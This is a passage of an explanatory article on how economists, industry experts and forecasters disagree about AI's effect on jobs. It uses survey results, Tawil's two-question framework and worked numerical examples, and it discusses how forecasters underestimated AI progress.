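Economists are less alarmed than Amodei, though they no longer dismiss the idea that AI threatens jobs. In 2026, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and other researchers asked economists what they expected over the next five and 25 years. Most expected growth to be slightly faster but close to historical patterns, according to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). They thought rapid progress in AI was unlikely but plausible, and that it would eliminate millions of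 jobs if it happened. People in the AI industry gave fairly similar answers, so the two groups may disagree less than the most quoted predictions suggest.

Transformer cites a survey of hundreds of industry experts in which 75 percent expected white-collar employment to grow more slowly or shrink by 2030. The 75 percent would include an expert who expected white-collar jobs to grow by 1 percent a year instead of 2, as well as one who expected the number of jobs to fall.

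Anthropic surveyed 10,980 Americans in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, then put their answers into its model. The typical answers implied an economy 10 percent larger in 2030 than without AI, and unemployment of around 5 percent. About one respondent in ten gave answers that produced something like the extreme scenario. The survey isn't independent support for the scenarios, because respondents gave only their beliefs about AI and the job figures come from Anthropic's model.

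### Why forecasters disagree

In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) traces most of the disagreement to two questions: how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how many new jobs will appear.

| Group | When AI does many tasks reliably | New jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Too few | Amodei, Korinek |
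| The patient | After more than 10 years | A moderate number | Arvind Narayanan, Daron Acemoglu |
| The excited | Views vary | Many | Marc Andreessen, Autor |

Autor only partly fits the last group, because he thinks large-scale job creation is possible but not assured. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses.

The official projections are close to the patient view on the first question because they assume technology will advance at its historical pace. They also assume full employment, which settles the second question. Anthropic's extreme scenario matches the alarmed view on both questions, at least for knowledge work.

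An example shows how much each question matters. In an economy with 1,000 skilled jobs, AI takes over either 10 or 40 percent of the work, and new skilled work appears for either 50 or 300 people.

| | New work for 50 people | New work for 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over 10% | 950 jobs | 1,200 jobs |
| AI takes over 40% | 650 jobs | 900 jobs |

### Being right about AI and wrong about jobs

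Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but still predicted that AI would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September.

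Forecasters underestimated spending on AI too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. This is a good reason to take early dates for capable AI seriously and to be wary of projections that assume technology will advance at its usual pace.

A forecaster's accuracy about AI is weak evidence of their accuracy about employment. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs, AI takes over 40 percent of the work, and new work appears for 300 people, so 900 jobs remain. A forecaster who expected AI to take over only 10 percent, and new work for 50 people, would have predicted 950 jobs, which is 50 too many. Another who correctly predicted the 40 percent but also expected new work for only 50 people would have predicted 650, which is 250 too few.

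In software so far, AI has improved faster than most people expected, and the number of American developers has still grown. Professional forecasters disagree about whether this will last. In comments on *Software Developers*, a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, Nathan Metzger expects developers to be an early warning of mass job losses elsewhere, partly because the law is very unlikely to protect their jobs. Adonis da Silva thinks AI could be excellent at software development within two years without completely replacing developers.
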